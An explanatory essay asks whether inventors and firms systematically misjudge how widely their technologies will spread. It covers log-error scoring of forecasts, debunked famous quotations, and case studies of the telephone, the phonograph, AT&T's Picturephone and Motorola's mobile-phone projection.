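# Are technology creators systematically wrong about how widely their inventions will spread?

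## How a forecast of a technology's spread is scored

People who invent a technology, and the firms that sell it, often predict how many people will use it and by what date. Some of them left a number on record that can be compared with what happened. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting to include a machine's invention, timing and performance as well as its "rate of diffusion". Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users over time. A technology's creator is its inventor, or a firm or agency that develops and promotes it. An outside expert knows the field but has no direct stake in the product. Creators now include the heads of AI companies, who make forecasts about users, jobs and what their systems will be able to do.

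One common answer to whether creators are systematically wrong is that they expect too much. Firms have reasons to talk up their products, and the National Academies warn forecasters to expect bias in data from sources with a stake in how others interpret it. The opposite answer is that people, including creators, expect too little. The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium that most forecasters predict too little because an accurate picture of the future would sound ridiculous, and nobody wants to be dismissed. A third answer, known as Amara's law, is that people expect too much in the short term and too little in the long term.

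Roy Amara was an engineer who became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting group in California, in 1970. Boing Boing's obituary, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), opens with the standard wording of Amara's law, that people "overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" and underestimate it in the long run. It is unclear where Amara first said this. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Matt Ridley reports a conversation with Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984. Saffo told him that the first instance was probably buried in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, that vaguer versions go back to the early 1900s, and that Amara regarded the idea as a rule of thumb and did not name it after himself. Colleagues were using the name by June 2001. One wrote that month, in an email Atkins reposted in *Amara's law* (2001),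 that people at the institute disagreed about the exact wording. Technology creators have adopted the idea too. WIST (2023), a quotations site, includes Bill Gates's 1996 version, which defines the short run as two years and the long run as ten.

Amara's law is hard to test as a claim about diffusion. It describes a technology's effect, which can keep growing long after the number of users has levelled off. It also gives no dates, so almost any early disappointment or late surprise can count as confirmation. Ridley adds dates. He says people expect too much of a technology over the first ten years, too little over the first twenty, and about the right amount at fifteen. With dates attached, the law fails if a technology spreads faster in its first years than its creator expected, or if decades later it still has fewer users than its creator forecast.

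### The S-curve and the log error

Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. Forecasters have several formulas for it. The simplest is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the number of users at time t. K is the saturation level, the number of users at which growth stops. r is the growth rate. In the early years the number of users multiplies by about e^r each year, so r = 0.5 means growth of roughly 65% a year. The midpoint t₀ is when the technology has K/2 users and is gaining them fastest.

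A forecaster can get K, t₀ or r wrong separately. An error in K is a size error, a mistake about how many people will use the technology. An error in t₀ is a timing error. An error in r is a mistake about speed, which also makes the forecast wrong at any given date. These errors are hard to tell apart early on, because growth looks purely exponential while N is far below K. A market twice as large with a somewhat later midpoint produces almost the same first few years of sales. Fitting an S-curve to early data is therefore a risky way to estimate the saturation level, a problem that comes up again with nuclear power and solar panels.

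The National Academies would judge a forecast mainly by whether it led to better decisions, and an inaccurate forecast can pass that test. Looking for bias requires the cruder test of accuracy. A convenient measure is the log error, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to the outcome. Suppose a firm forecasts 50,000 users by the end of its third year and gets 500,000. The ratio is 0.1 and the log error is −1, an undershoot by a factor of ten. A forecast of 5 million would have given a log error of +1, an overshoot by the same factor. Missing by a factor of two gives a log error of about −0.3 or +0.3.

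Percentage errors make overestimates look worse than equivalent underestimates. If the outcome is 500,000, a forecast of 5 million is 900% too high and a forecast of 50,000 is 90% too low, although both are off by a factor of ten. No forecast can be more than 100% too low, so an average of percentage errors skews towards overestimation even when the errors balance. Log error avoids this problem but is undefined when the outcome is zero, so for a product that never went on sale, only the forecast's timing can be scored.

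An invented technology shows how mistakes about the curve turn into log errors. It saturates at a million users, has a growth rate of 0.5 and reaches its midpoint in year 10. That gives it about 76,000 users in year 5 and 924,000 in year 15. Here are four wrong forecasts of it:

| Forecast | Log error in year 5 | Log error in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation at 500,000, the rest right | −0.30 | −0.30 |
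| Midpoint in year 7, the rest right | +0.55 | +0.03 |
| Growth rate of 0.25, the rest right | +0.47 | −0.08 |
| Saturation at 500,000 and midpoint in year 7 | +0.25 | −0.27 |

A forecast that is wrong only in placing the midpoint of adoption three years too early will be three and a half times too high in year 5 but almost correct by year 15. A comparison at a single date therefore cannot show whether the creator misjudged how widely the technology would spread or when it would spread.

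The last two rows reproduce Amara's law. A forecaster can produce that pattern by predicting steady growth when actual adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, or by setting the midpoint too early and the saturation level too low. Predicting steady growth is a single mistake, which fits the explanation in Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column by the economist Shane Greenstein. Greenstein traces both halves of the law to technologists' single habit of looking at the technology and neglecting the economic system it enters. They miss short-run frictions such as purchasing procedures, compatibility checks and staff training, and they miss the combined effect of many firms' adaptations in the long run.

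One log error, however large, is no evidence of a lean. Take ten invented forecasts with log errors of +0.9, −0.7, +0.4, −1.0, +0.6, −0.3, +1.1, −0.8, +0.2 and −0.4. These are bad forecasts, out by a factor of more than four on average. But five are too high and five too low, and their mean is zero. That is scatter. Now keep the sizes and make every error positive except the 0.2. The forecasts are exactly as far out as before, yet nine of the ten overshoot and the mean is +0.6, about four times too high. That is directional bias, a tendency of errors to fall on one side. The difference has practical value, because a reader can correct for a lean by dividing the next forecast by four, whereas scatter only justifies a wider range around it. (The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) has a different meaning for "forecasting bias": incompleteness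 in a forecaster's data or methods.)

Ten forecasts are a small sample. If overshoots and undershoots were equally likely, nine or more of the ten errors would fall on the same side about 2% of the time, but seven or more would do so about a third of the time. Seven overshoots in ten are therefore weak evidence of systematic error. These percentages also hold only if the forecasts are independent, and ten statements by one chief executive about one product are closer to a single repeated forecast.

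### Forecasts, targets and promises

A number that a creator states in public may be a target or a promise rather than a forecast. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, a target is what they aim for, and a promise is what they tell customers or investors to expect. The wording is often the same for all three. "A million units by 2030" could be the finance department's central estimate, a goal for the sales staff, or a line in a pitch to investors.

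A failed forecast shows that the person who made it held a wrong belief, but a missed target is much weaker evidence of one. Managers often set targets they expect to miss, because they think a team aiming for a million sales will sell more than a team aiming for six hundred thousand. If a manager privately put the chance of a million at one in five and the team then sold six hundred thousand, the manager's beliefs were not far wrong. Someone making a promise may also gain from being believed, whatever happens later. The National Research Council advises forecasters to ask who would benefit most, or be hurt most, by the technology. Better evidence of what creators believed comes from how they spent their own money, such as the size of the factory they built or the stock they ordered, and from internal plans that outsiders were not meant to see.

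Missed promises still count against the creators who made them. For a listener deciding how far to discount creators' numbers, it hardly matters whether an overshoot came from sincere error or from salesmanship. The record of public statements is fairly direct evidence of how large that discount should be, but only weak evidence of whether creators believe their own numbers.

Creators also have some power over the outcome because they set the price, choose the launch date and can cancel the product. Their sales forecasts may therefore be wrong because they changed the plan, whereas an outside expert's wrong forecast is a misjudgment.

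### Forecasts with a date

Many forecasts take the form "on sale by 2020", which can be wrong only by being too optimistic. Such a forecast is wrong if the product arrives in 2023 but right if it arrives in 2011, even if the forecaster expected 2019 and was off by eight years.

If an unbiased forecaster names, for each of a hundred products, the year by which it has an even chance of being on sale, about fifty products will miss their date. Every miss will be on the optimistic side, because products that arrive early count as correct. Someone who looks only at the misses will wrongly conclude that the forecaster is too optimistic.

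In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as likely "before the year 2000", and about 45% came true, according to Open Philanthropy. Every miss was an overshoot, because a forecast worded that way can fail only if the innovation arrives late or never. The wording doesn't fully excuse Kahn and Wiener, because they also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. If that means they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive in time, they were badly overconfident. Open Philanthropy finds this reading plausible but not obvious. The tally doesn't show how many of the successful forecasts came true sooner than Kahn and Wiener had in mind.

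Two changes to the scoring help. The first is to count the years between the date the forecaster thought most likely and the date the product arrived, so that an early arrival shows the forecast was too pessimistic. If the product still does not exist, only a minimum error can be given, such as six years, and it grows with time. The second is to include forecasts of the form "not before 2040", which can fail only by being too pessimistic. Sceptics tend to make forecasts of that sort, while creators tend to make the "by 2020" sort. Comparing the two groups' failures will therefore make creators look too optimistic and sceptics too pessimistic, even if both were equally good judges.

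### Famous mistakes and the "five computers"

Much of what people believe about this subject comes from collections of famous bad predictions. These collections leave out the successful predictions, so they cannot yield a failure rate. They also favor predictions that were too pessimistic. People remember a dismissive remark about the computer because the computer succeeded, but few remember an equally wrong forecast of high sales for a product that nobody bought. Scored collections, which set out to count successes as well as failures, are a better guide.

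Some of the remarks are genuine, such as the 1998 prediction by the economist Paul Krugman, recalled by Ridley, that by about 2005 the internet's economic impact would prove no greater than the fax machine's. Krugman was an outside expert by the definition above. Many of the other remarks are doubtful. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that Kevin Maney, a journalist at USA Today, checked about half a dozen well-known technology quotations and found only one to be real. One of the fakes was Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of memory is enough for anyone.

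Another was the line credited to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, and usually dated 1943: "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers." Maney, who had written a biography of Watson, could find no speech, document or article of the time that contained it. In 1965 the German magazine Der Spiegel printed something similar, saying that Watson had put American demand at five machines at most. In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro could trace the "world market" wording back only to a 1981 book of misguided predictions. The date also varied. A 1985 San Diego newspaper column gave it as 1958, and a 1986 message on Usenet, an early online discussion network, gave 1943. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Watson calls the quotation "probably apocryphal".

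IBM has its own explanation. In April 1953 Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders about one particular machine, the IBM 701, which rented for between $12,000 and $18,000 a month. IBM had taken a paper plan of it to some 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and came home with 18. If the legend did start there, a forecast for one sales trip turned into a forecast for the world, and the half of the story in which demand beat expectations fell away. As a forecast, the five has a log error of about −0.56. (In an autobiography Watson Jr. later gave other figures, 11 firm takers and 10 possible ones.)

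Another IBM estimate was too high. After the Korean War broke out in 1950, IBM's James Birkenstock and Cuthbert Hurd recommended building a general-purpose scientific computer and thought they could find customers for thirty, according to History of Computer Communications. IBM eventually shipped 19 of the machine, the 701, so the estimate has a log error of +0.20. That score is rough because the estimate had no date attached. IBM's two estimates for the 701 missed in opposite directions, and both errors were far smaller than the one in the legend.

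Other people of the period did expect very few computers. Sir Charles Darwin, head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and grandson of the naturalist, wrote in 1946 that one machine might be enough for the whole country. The computer designer Howard Aiken recalled in 1952 that half a dozen in laboratories had once seemed enough for the United States. Watson's forecast of five is apocryphal, but the engineer Gordon Bell has pointed out that if Watson had made it in 1943, it would have held for about ten years, so it would be wrong only if scored over a longer period.

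In a 2004 study, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho reviewed the published forecasts for computers from the mid-1940s to 1964 (abstract in the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*). They found that experts failed to foresee the computer's importance only before 1950. Expectations became wildly optimistic in the 1950s, but sales also soared, which kept the forecasts from failing.

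In each of the cases that follow, from the telephone to ChatGPT, somebody left a number or a date that a reader can check. Choosing cases this way favours technologies famous enough for someone to have kept the papers, and creators confident enough to name a figure. Because the cases are not a random sample, the share of overshoots among them cannot be used to estimate the share among all creators' forecasts.

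## The telephone and the phonograph, 1876 to 1914

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in March 1876, and Thomas Edison invented the phonograph the following year. By the end of 1878 both men had written down what they expected people to do with their machines. Bell's expectations held up well. Edison also expected his machine to spread everywhere, but he designed it for office dictation, and most of its eventual buyers wanted music.

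### Bell, Hubbard and Vail

In 1878 Bell wrote from London to the organisers of the Electric Telephone Company, a new British venture. He believed that "wires will unite the head offices of the Telephone Company in different cities", so that people in distant parts of a country could talk to each other. History of Computer Communications' *Alexander Graham Bell and Bell Telephone Co*, which dates the letter to the autumn of 1877, also credits Bell with the view that people would one day consider a telephone indispensable in every house. Bell's first customers, by contrast, leased telephones in pairs and strung their own wire between two buildings. The first commercial exchange, where an operator could connect any subscriber to any other, opened in New Haven only in January 1878.

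Bell was right about the network but set no date for it. In 1880 the longest working line was 28 miles, according to History of Computer Communications' *Vail Joins the Bell Telephone Company*. Long-distance service linked Boston and New York in 1884 and reached Chicago in 1892 and San Francisco in 1914. A telephone in every house took longer still. NCpedia's *Primary Source*, a text from the 1920s, gives a national total of more than 17 million telephones, or one for every seven people. Many of those were in offices, so a prediction of a telephone in every house by 1925 would have been too optimistic.

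Gardiner Hubbard, the lawyer who helped finance Bell's experiments and became his father-in-law, did give a number. He wrote in *Report from Gardiner Greene Hubbard to the Stockholders and Directors* in early 1879 that the Bell company had about 12,000 telephones on lease and "shall soon have over 100,000 telephones in actual use". By February 1880 it had 60,873 and was about to take over another 56,000 from Western Union, the telegraph company. If "soon" means a year, the log error is +0.22 on the company's own growth and −0.07 with Western Union's telephones included. That is a good forecast of an eightfold rise, especially since Hubbard had a motive to exaggerate. He was trying to calm stockholders because the company had spent its $75,000 of working capital in six months and owed about $40,000.

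Hubbard was much worse at forecasting costs. He expected the Chicago exchange to cost no more than $5,000. The estimate rose to between $12,000 and $15,000 by September 1878 and to about $30,000 by late November. The bill eventually exceeded $40,000, more than eight times the original figure.

Theodore Vail gave up a senior post in the Railway Mail Service in 1878 to become the company's general manager. His version of Bell's idea was to have exchanges in all the major cities, with long-distance lines between them, before Bell's patents expired in 1893 and 1894, so that any later competitor would have to build a national system from scratch. The lines reached Chicago in time but not the west coast. The plan was a target rather than a prediction, but Vail acted as though he believed in it. He put what little money he had into the New York affiliate, and in 1879 he refused to give up long-distance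 calling to settle with Western Union, although some shareholders would have agreed.

| Date | US telephones | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 1877 | 3,000 | Bell company |
| Early 1879 | About 12,000 | Bell company |
| February 1880 | About 117,000 | Bell company and Western Union |
| 1900 | Nearly 600,000 | Bell system only |
| 1905 | 2.2 million | Bell system only |
| 1910 | 5.8 million | Bell system only |
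| Mid-1920s | More than 17 million | Whole country |

The figures for 1900 to 1910 come from Elon University. Its figure for about 1880, almost 49,000, is lower than the one from Bell and Western Union, probably because they counted instruments and some subscribers had two. On Elon's numbers, the number of telephones grew twelvefold in the twenty years to 1900 and tenfold in the following decade. In 1900 there was still only about one Bell telephone for every 130 Americans, so for more than twenty years a sceptic could have cited the count as evidence that Bell had exaggerated.

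### The doubters

Hubbard was one of the first to doubt the telephone. When Bell told him and his other backer in 1875 that he thought he could send speech down a wire, they urged him not to waste time on a toy, because the money was in better telegraphs. Wondermark's *True Stuff* quotes Hubbard telling Bell to abandon his "foolish telephone" if he wanted to marry Hubbard's daughter. Hochfelder's *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (2002) cites a letter of January 1878 in which Hubbard doubted that anyone could make a valuable instrument under Bell's 1876 patents, though he had a higher opinion of the 1877 patents. By the time he forecast 100,000 telephones, he had more than a year and a half of leases on which to base the estimate.

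Elisha Gray, who would later file his own telephone claim hours after Bell, wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* lists this as a failure of foresight. Taken literally, Gray's statement was correct, since nobody had yet sent an intelligible sentence by telephone.

American Heritage treats a letter to Vail in the same way. Vail's superior, an assistant postmaster general, told him in 1878 that he was throwing away a good position for a "damned old Yankee notion". But the letter's only checkable forecast is that within a year or two there would be more telephone companies than there were sewing machine companies. The official was predicting too many competitors rather than too few customers, and he had a point. Between 1880 and 1893 the Bell company filed 600 suits against firms it accused of infringing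 its patents.

William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, did expect lower demand, at least in Britain. He said in 1878 that Americans needed telephones more because they were short of servants, whereas Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. The Post Office ran the British telegraphs and had turned down Bell's English patent.

### Western Union's refusal

The Western Union memo that called putting telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it" is a fabrication. In the best-known story about the telephone, an internal committee wrote it after Bell and Hubbard offered the company their patents for $100,000 in 1876. A search by Wondermark, building on research by Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the text in any document up to 1950. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Richard Levine,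 who published it there, told Lapsley in 2011 that he had combined two similar versions, one familiar to Boston engineers in the late 1950s and the other from an MIT professor's files. The memo's supposed recipient, Chauncey Depew, was a railway lawyer who never ran Western Union. British Telephones' *Quotes on the Phone* has two other wordings, one attributed to the minutes of an 1876 meeting and the other to an 1877 memo.

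Some kind of offer probably was made. The $100,000 figure rests on what Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, recalled decades later. Hochfelder finds signs of negotiations from October 1876 to December 1877 in Hubbard's correspondence, but the letterbooks of Western Union's executives contain no mention of any before February 1878.

There is better evidence that Western Union's president, William Orton, dismissed the telephone as a toy. Depew recalled in his memoirs that Hubbard had offered him a one-sixth share of Bell's invention for $10,000 and that he had gone to Orton for advice. Orton called it a toy and said that if it did have any value, Western Union owned Gray's patent and could make Bell's device worthless. When Depew wavered, Orton came to his house that evening to talk him out of investing. Orton may have been protecting a friend's money, but he was also keeping $10,000 away from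 a possible competitor, so his remark is poor evidence of what he expected. Hubbard's price valued the whole invention at $60,000, which suggests that the promoters either expected far less than they later said or badly needed cash.

Western Union had business reasons for caution. Its customers were mostly firms, and its executives thought firms wanted a written record of their messages. It could also send four telegrams at once down a single wire, while a telephone line carried one conversation over a short distance. Wondermark adds that Orton hated Hubbard, who had lobbied Congress for a rival telegraph company. Hochfelder doubts that Orton hated him, because Hubbard's papers show that the two men were on friendly terms and even dined together.

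Whatever Orton said, Western Union acted as if the telephone had value. It hired Edison to invent a better transmitter and set up a telephone subsidiary in December 1877. Less than two years later it had more than 56,000 telephones in 55 cities, nearly as many as Bell. It left the business in November 1879 because its lawyers expected the courts to uphold Bell's patents and because the financier Jay Gould was threatening its telegraph business. In return it received a fifth of Bell's telephone royalties for seventeen years, about $7 million in all. Earlier in the talks, Western Union had been willing to settle in Bell's favour if it could keep long-distance communication, where the telephone might compete with telegrams.

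### Pool's study of telephone forecasts

Letters and anecdotes like these survive because somebody found them interesting. Ithiel de Sola Pool, who directed a research programme on communications policy at MIT, was more systematic. For a 1983 book, he collected 186 predictions about the telephone made over 65 years, starting in 1876. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, applied his method to early predictions about the internet. They recorded who made each prediction and which field it concerned, then sorted the predictions into Pool's four types: how people would use the technology, how a particular use would change society, how wide use in general would change society, and everything else.

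Pool thought that some forecasts "were done well and some were done badly", and he found it hard to say what set the better forecasters apart. Book and Frontani report that the people who made the best predictions considered the market and the technology together. Few forecasters did this. Most of the predictions touched on the economics of telephone service, but Pool found little market analysis behind them. Bell's promoters Hubbard and Vail fit Pool's description of the better forecasters, because they knew both how far a voice would carry on their lines and what a subscriber in Philadelphia would pay per month.

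Some people expected the telephone to defeat crime, which looks naive in hindsight. Pool and his colleagues found that these forecasts came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts in law enforcement. Others predicted that the telephone would help criminals. Developers could still get carried away about social effects. John J. Carty, a Bell engineer, correctly suggested in 1891 that telephones might one day work without wires, but he also expected a world telephone system to join all the people of the earth in one brotherhood.

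Pool's collection is more useful for judging who foresaw the telephone's uses than who foresaw the number of users. Three of his four types of prediction concern uses or social changes, and log error can't be calculated for those. He also warned that explaining the past is almost as hard as predicting the future.

### Edison's list for the phonograph

Edison, like Western Union, thought the telephone was limited because it left no written record. In *The Phonograph and its Future*, published in the North American Review in 1878, he wrote that people could therefore use it only for "simple conversational chit-chat" and unimportant business. He proposed attaching a phonograph, but chit-chat turned out to be one of the main reasons people wanted a telephone.

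The rest of the article is a list of uses for the phonograph, which then recorded sound as dents in a sheet of tinfoil. Edison said that he would leave the merely possible to the newspapers and confine himself to "the actual and the probable". This is how his main items fared:

| Use | What Edison expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and dictation | The "main utility": businessmen would post spoken letters and do without clerks | Offices bought dictating machines, but spoken letters did not replace written ones |
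| Books | Recorded readings for the blind, the sick and people with busy hands | Talking books for the blind became established in the 1930s, and a wider market came later |
| Teaching | Lessons in elocution and spelling | Recorded language courses found a small market |
| Music | Friends would record songs, and a singer's voice would replace the musical box | Professional recordings became the main business |
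| Family record | Recordings of relatives' voices would "outrank the photograph" | Photographs remained far more common |
| Toys | A talking doll by Christmas 1878 | Edison's doll went on sale in 1890 and failed within weeks |
| Clocks | A clock that announced the time and called people to lunch | Talking clocks remained a novelty |
| Speeches | Great men's voices in every town | Record companies sold some speeches |
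| Telephone calls | Automatic recording, at about the same time as the other uses | Home answering machines became common about a century later |

Edison also mentioned advertising, without giving details. The doll is the only item with a firm date, and it was more than eleven years late. He gave no numbers for the phonograph as a whole, but he clearly expected it to spread very widely. He explained what to do if a correspondent in Hong Kong did not yet own one in the early days, "ere it has become universally adopted".

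Music was fifth on Edison's list, after letters, dictation, books and education. His example was a friend who sings into the machine on a morning call and whose recording delights the company that evening. He came closer to the record industry under the heading of musical boxes, where he imagined reproducing the voice of the soprano Adelina Patti. His account of the machine's faults explains the order of his list. His assistants could transcribe a newspaper column from the phonograph without missing a word, and the only noticeable loss was in the quality of the voice. He called that quality "a non-essential in the practical application of the apparatus", which was true for business letters but not for songs.

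A spoken letter was also useless unless the recipient owned a phonograph, a problem Edison noticed but thought would disappear. Musical records avoided this problem because the first buyer in a town could enjoy them as much as the thousandth. Early telephone customers had avoided it by leasing two telephones at once, and exchanges then made each telephone more useful as more people joined.

Edison kept to his view for at least ten years. The phonograph needed much more work, and he spent much of that time on other things. In *The Perfected Phonograph* (1888), he declared that "the predictions which I made at that time are now verified", although the improved machine was only about to reach the public. A writer of the time, excerpted on the history website Bunk, more cautiously called its entry into everyday life "a question for the future". Manufacturers did sell the phonograph and its rival,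 the graphophone, as replacements for stenographers, according to Recording History's *Building the American Dictating Machine Industry*. But by 1892 the phonograph companies' trade paper, The Phonogram, was carrying an advertisement for records of bands, banjos, piccolos and vocalists alongside its articles on dictation.

American Heritage repeats a claim that Edison thought the phonograph was "not of any commercial value". If he ever said so, he did not hold that view in 1878, when he recommended the phonograph to a wide range of users, from schoolteachers to telegraph companies.

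Alexander Ellis, a philologist whose work had helped interest Bell in electrical sound, reviewed a phonograph for Nature in April 1878. Ptak recounts that Ellis found its reproduction poor and saw only limited uses for it, mostly in his own research. Ellis had no product to protect, and he was right about the tinfoil machine. Orton's dismissal of the telephone deserves less weight as a forecast, because talking down Bell's prospects helped Western Union whether or not he believed it. But even a fair-minded critic could have gone wrong by judging Edison's optimism by the use he put first. Someone who correctly predicted in 1878 that businessmen would keep writing letters could easily have concluded that few people would ever own a phonograph.

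## The Picturephone and the mobile phone

By the 1960s AT&T, the company that Bell and Vail had started, ran most of the American telephone network. In 1970 it began renting out the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a screen. It expected a million to be in use within ten years, but there were never more than about 500. In 1980 Motorola, which made two-way radios and car phones, projected how many mobile phones ten large American markets would have in 2000, and its figure was roughly a hundred times too low.

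### AT&T's million Picturephones

AT&T had shown a prototype at the 1964 New York World's Fair and opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. The 1970 model was for offices and homes. The mayor of Pittsburgh made the first commercial call on 30 June to the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who was about a block away (Young, 2020, *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*). Service began the next day at eight companies. New York was supposed to launch too but had to withdraw because its network wasn't good enough (TechSpot, 2020, *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago*). The service cost $160 a month, including 30 minutes of calls, according to Engadget.

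Accounts of AT&T's forecast differ. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives 50,000 sets in 25 cities for 1975 and also gives a million for 1980. Neither cites an AT&T document. A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, wrote in 1992 that the company had expected sales "into the tens of thousands" (quoted in NYU's *The PicturePhone*), which fits the 50,000 figure better. The forecast of a million appears in both accounts and in Jonvallen's *The dream of the videophone*, but these writers may all have taken it from one source. Noam's *Research Demands on Demand Research* (2014) quotes a higher forecast, made in 1963, of 10 million picture phones in American households by 1980. If both forecasts are accurate, AT&T cut its forecast for 1980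 to a tenth before the launch.

A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. In March 1972 Julius Molnar, the executive vice president of AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, told his department heads that the launches had "hardly been howling successes". Paint & Pipette's *The Perils Of Market Research* quotes his figures of eight paying customers with 30 sets in Pittsburgh, and 46 with 166 sets in Chicago, where AT&T had halved the price. Chicago customers had ordered another 128 sets. Engadget counts about 450 sets in use by 1973, the year AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide.

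Measured against those 450 sets, the forecast for 1975 has a log error of +2.3 if it was 100,000 and +2.0 if it was 50,000, so it was far too high either way. The forecast for 1980 has a log error of at least +3.3, which means it was more than two thousand times too high.

AT&T seems to have believed its forecasts, since it spent about $500 million on development. Molnar predicted in *The Picture of the Future*, published in Bell Laboratories Record in 1969, that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before the end of the century, as the telephone had displaced letters and telegrams. He based this partly on colleagues who liked using the sets for calls between Bell Labs and AT&T's headquarters, but they worked for the company that made the product and had people to call on it.

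### The network problem

Picturephone users could see only other people who had one. In Pittsburgh in 1972, eight customers had 30 sets between them, an average of fewer than four each. A typical user could therefore see two or three colleagues and about 26 people at other firms, nearly all within a short drive. Economists call this a network effect, meaning a product is worth more to each user when more people have it.

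Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Labs, published a model of the problem in 1974, with video calls as his main example. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, explains its simplest version. Each person has some maximum price, w, that they would pay if everyone else subscribed. These maximum prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only a fraction f of the population subscribes, the service is worth f × w to that person, who will subscribe only if this is at least the price, p. The share of people who want the service is then:

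f* = 1 − p/f

When f is below p, nobody wants the service. The number of subscribers grows when f* is greater than f, shrinks when f* is less than f, and stays the same when the two are equal.

At a price of 0.16, the number of subscribers can hold steady at 20% or 80% of the population. If 19% subscribe, the service is worth its price only to people whose w is above 0.84, about 16% of the population. Once the others leave, it is worth its price to nobody, so the remaining subscribers leave too. If 21% subscribe, 24% want the service, then 33%, then 51%, and the number climbs towards 80%. The 20% level is therefore the critical mass. At any price above 0.25 there is no critical mass, and the service shrinks to nothing however many people start with it, even though three quarters of the population would pay more than 0.25 if everyone had it.

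If a product needs a critical mass of users, pricing it slightly too high can leave it with almost no sales, even if its maker is right about how much people would like it once everyone had it. An ordinary product would only sell somewhat less than its maker hoped. A company can therefore make an error as large as AT&T's without misjudging people's tastes as badly. Rohlfs considered two remedies, free service for a carefully chosen group and a low introductory price that rises later. He warned that the promotional costs could be "ruinous (albeit temporary)". AT&T's half-price offer in Chicago was a mild version of the introductory price.

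Small groups can avoid the problem, since two people who mainly want to see each other need only two sets. Bell's first customers likewise leased telephones in pairs. Bell Labs understood this and planned to start with large companies. Irwin Dorros, one of the system's planners, wrote in Bell Laboratories Record that executives of a corporation with offices in different places formed "a natural 'community'" for the service. In a 1969 trial, Bell Labs put 41 sets in Westinghouse's Pittsburgh and New York offices, linked the two cities, and reported that users were enthusiastic.

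But when AT&T put the Picturephone on the market, it offered no long-distance service. The trial had therefore tested a more useful product than the one Pittsburgh firms could rent. Long-distance video was also expensive to carry. Under the plans in *The Picturephone System* (1971), one video call would take up as much capacity as 300 ordinary calls on one type of long-distance cable.

### Noll and Lipartito on the failure

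In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll argues that technology and cost had little to do with the Picturephone's failure. In Noll's view, most firms and households had little need to see the person they were calling, and for some users the picture made the call worse. When Noll asked lecture audiences about this, some people wanted to see the other person, very few wanted to be seen, and a number would have paid extra not to have video. A show of hands is weak evidence, since most of these people had never used a videophone. Chicago is better evidence, because halving the price there still attracted only 46 customers, though they too had few people to call.

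Noll also thought that large companies could not study their own products objectively. He wrote that once top management had committed itself to a product, market researchers would report only the good news. Yet he said that AT&T's research had shown that people didn't want the Picturephone. If he was right on both points, AT&T had this evidence and did not act on it.

*Prospects for video telephony*, a reply to Noll, argues that he overstated the Picturephone's failure. It cites field trials in which people kept using video phones, and it predicts that routine social calls will be the main use at home. Later events mostly support the reply. AT&T failed again with a $1,499 videophone in 1992, but Skype, FaceTime and Zoom eventually made video calls ordinary. *Invention & Technology* was still dismissing video calling as a niche product after 2000, so sceptics also forecast badly. But people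 got Skype and FaceTime on computers and smartphones they had bought for other reasons, so the popularity of these services doesn't refute Noll's argument that few people would have paid a large monthly fee for video alone.

In *Picturephone and the information age: The social meaning of failure* (2003), the historian Kenneth Lipartito treats failure as a social judgement that people make about a technology at a particular time. NYU's *Illusion of Failure* quotes his point that when a bold project fails, "others continue along the same road". One reader's response, *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), goes too far in calling the Picturephone the precursor of the internet, but Bell Labs did design the Picturephone network to carry computer data as well as faces, and by 1971 Alcoa could use its sets to look up stored records.

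AT&T's numerical forecasts were wrong even if Lipartito's argument is right, because they were about one product and gave dates. The argument matters more for Molnar's prediction about the end of the century. Molnar made a size error if Noll is right that people had little use for video, but a timing error of ten or twenty years if the Picturephone was an early attempt at something people later took up. The later spread of video calls favours the second reading, although they have not replaced voice calls or text messages.

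### Motorola's projection for 2000

AT&T was much less hopeful about mobile phones. In the autumn of 1971, while it was still trying to sell the Picturephone, a marketing study it had commissioned concluded that there was no market for mobile phones "at any price", according to Paint & Pipette. But at Motorola, the engineer Martin Cooper led the development of the first handheld mobile phone in 1973. Motorola Solutions quotes him arguing that people leave a car phone behind when they park but can take a portable one with them.

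Motorola's projection appeared in the trade magazine Electronic Business in November 1980. Time's *Shocker* reports that Motorola projected a total of 207,399 phones in ten major American markets in 2000. Time compares this with the 109 million wireless users in the whole country that year, about 525 times as many. The comparison is uneven because the projection covered only ten markets, and it is unclear whether Motorola meant subscribers, phones sold that year or all phones sold up to then.

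A fairer comparison needs the population of the ten markets, which Time does not name. If they were the ten largest metropolitan areas, they had about 90 million people in 2000, including outer suburbs. A reasonable guess under a narrower definition is 50 million. About 40% of consumers had mobile phones that year, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *An evolution from talk to text*. That share gives between 20 million and 36 million users, so Motorola's figure would be too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 170, a log error of −2.0 to −2.2.

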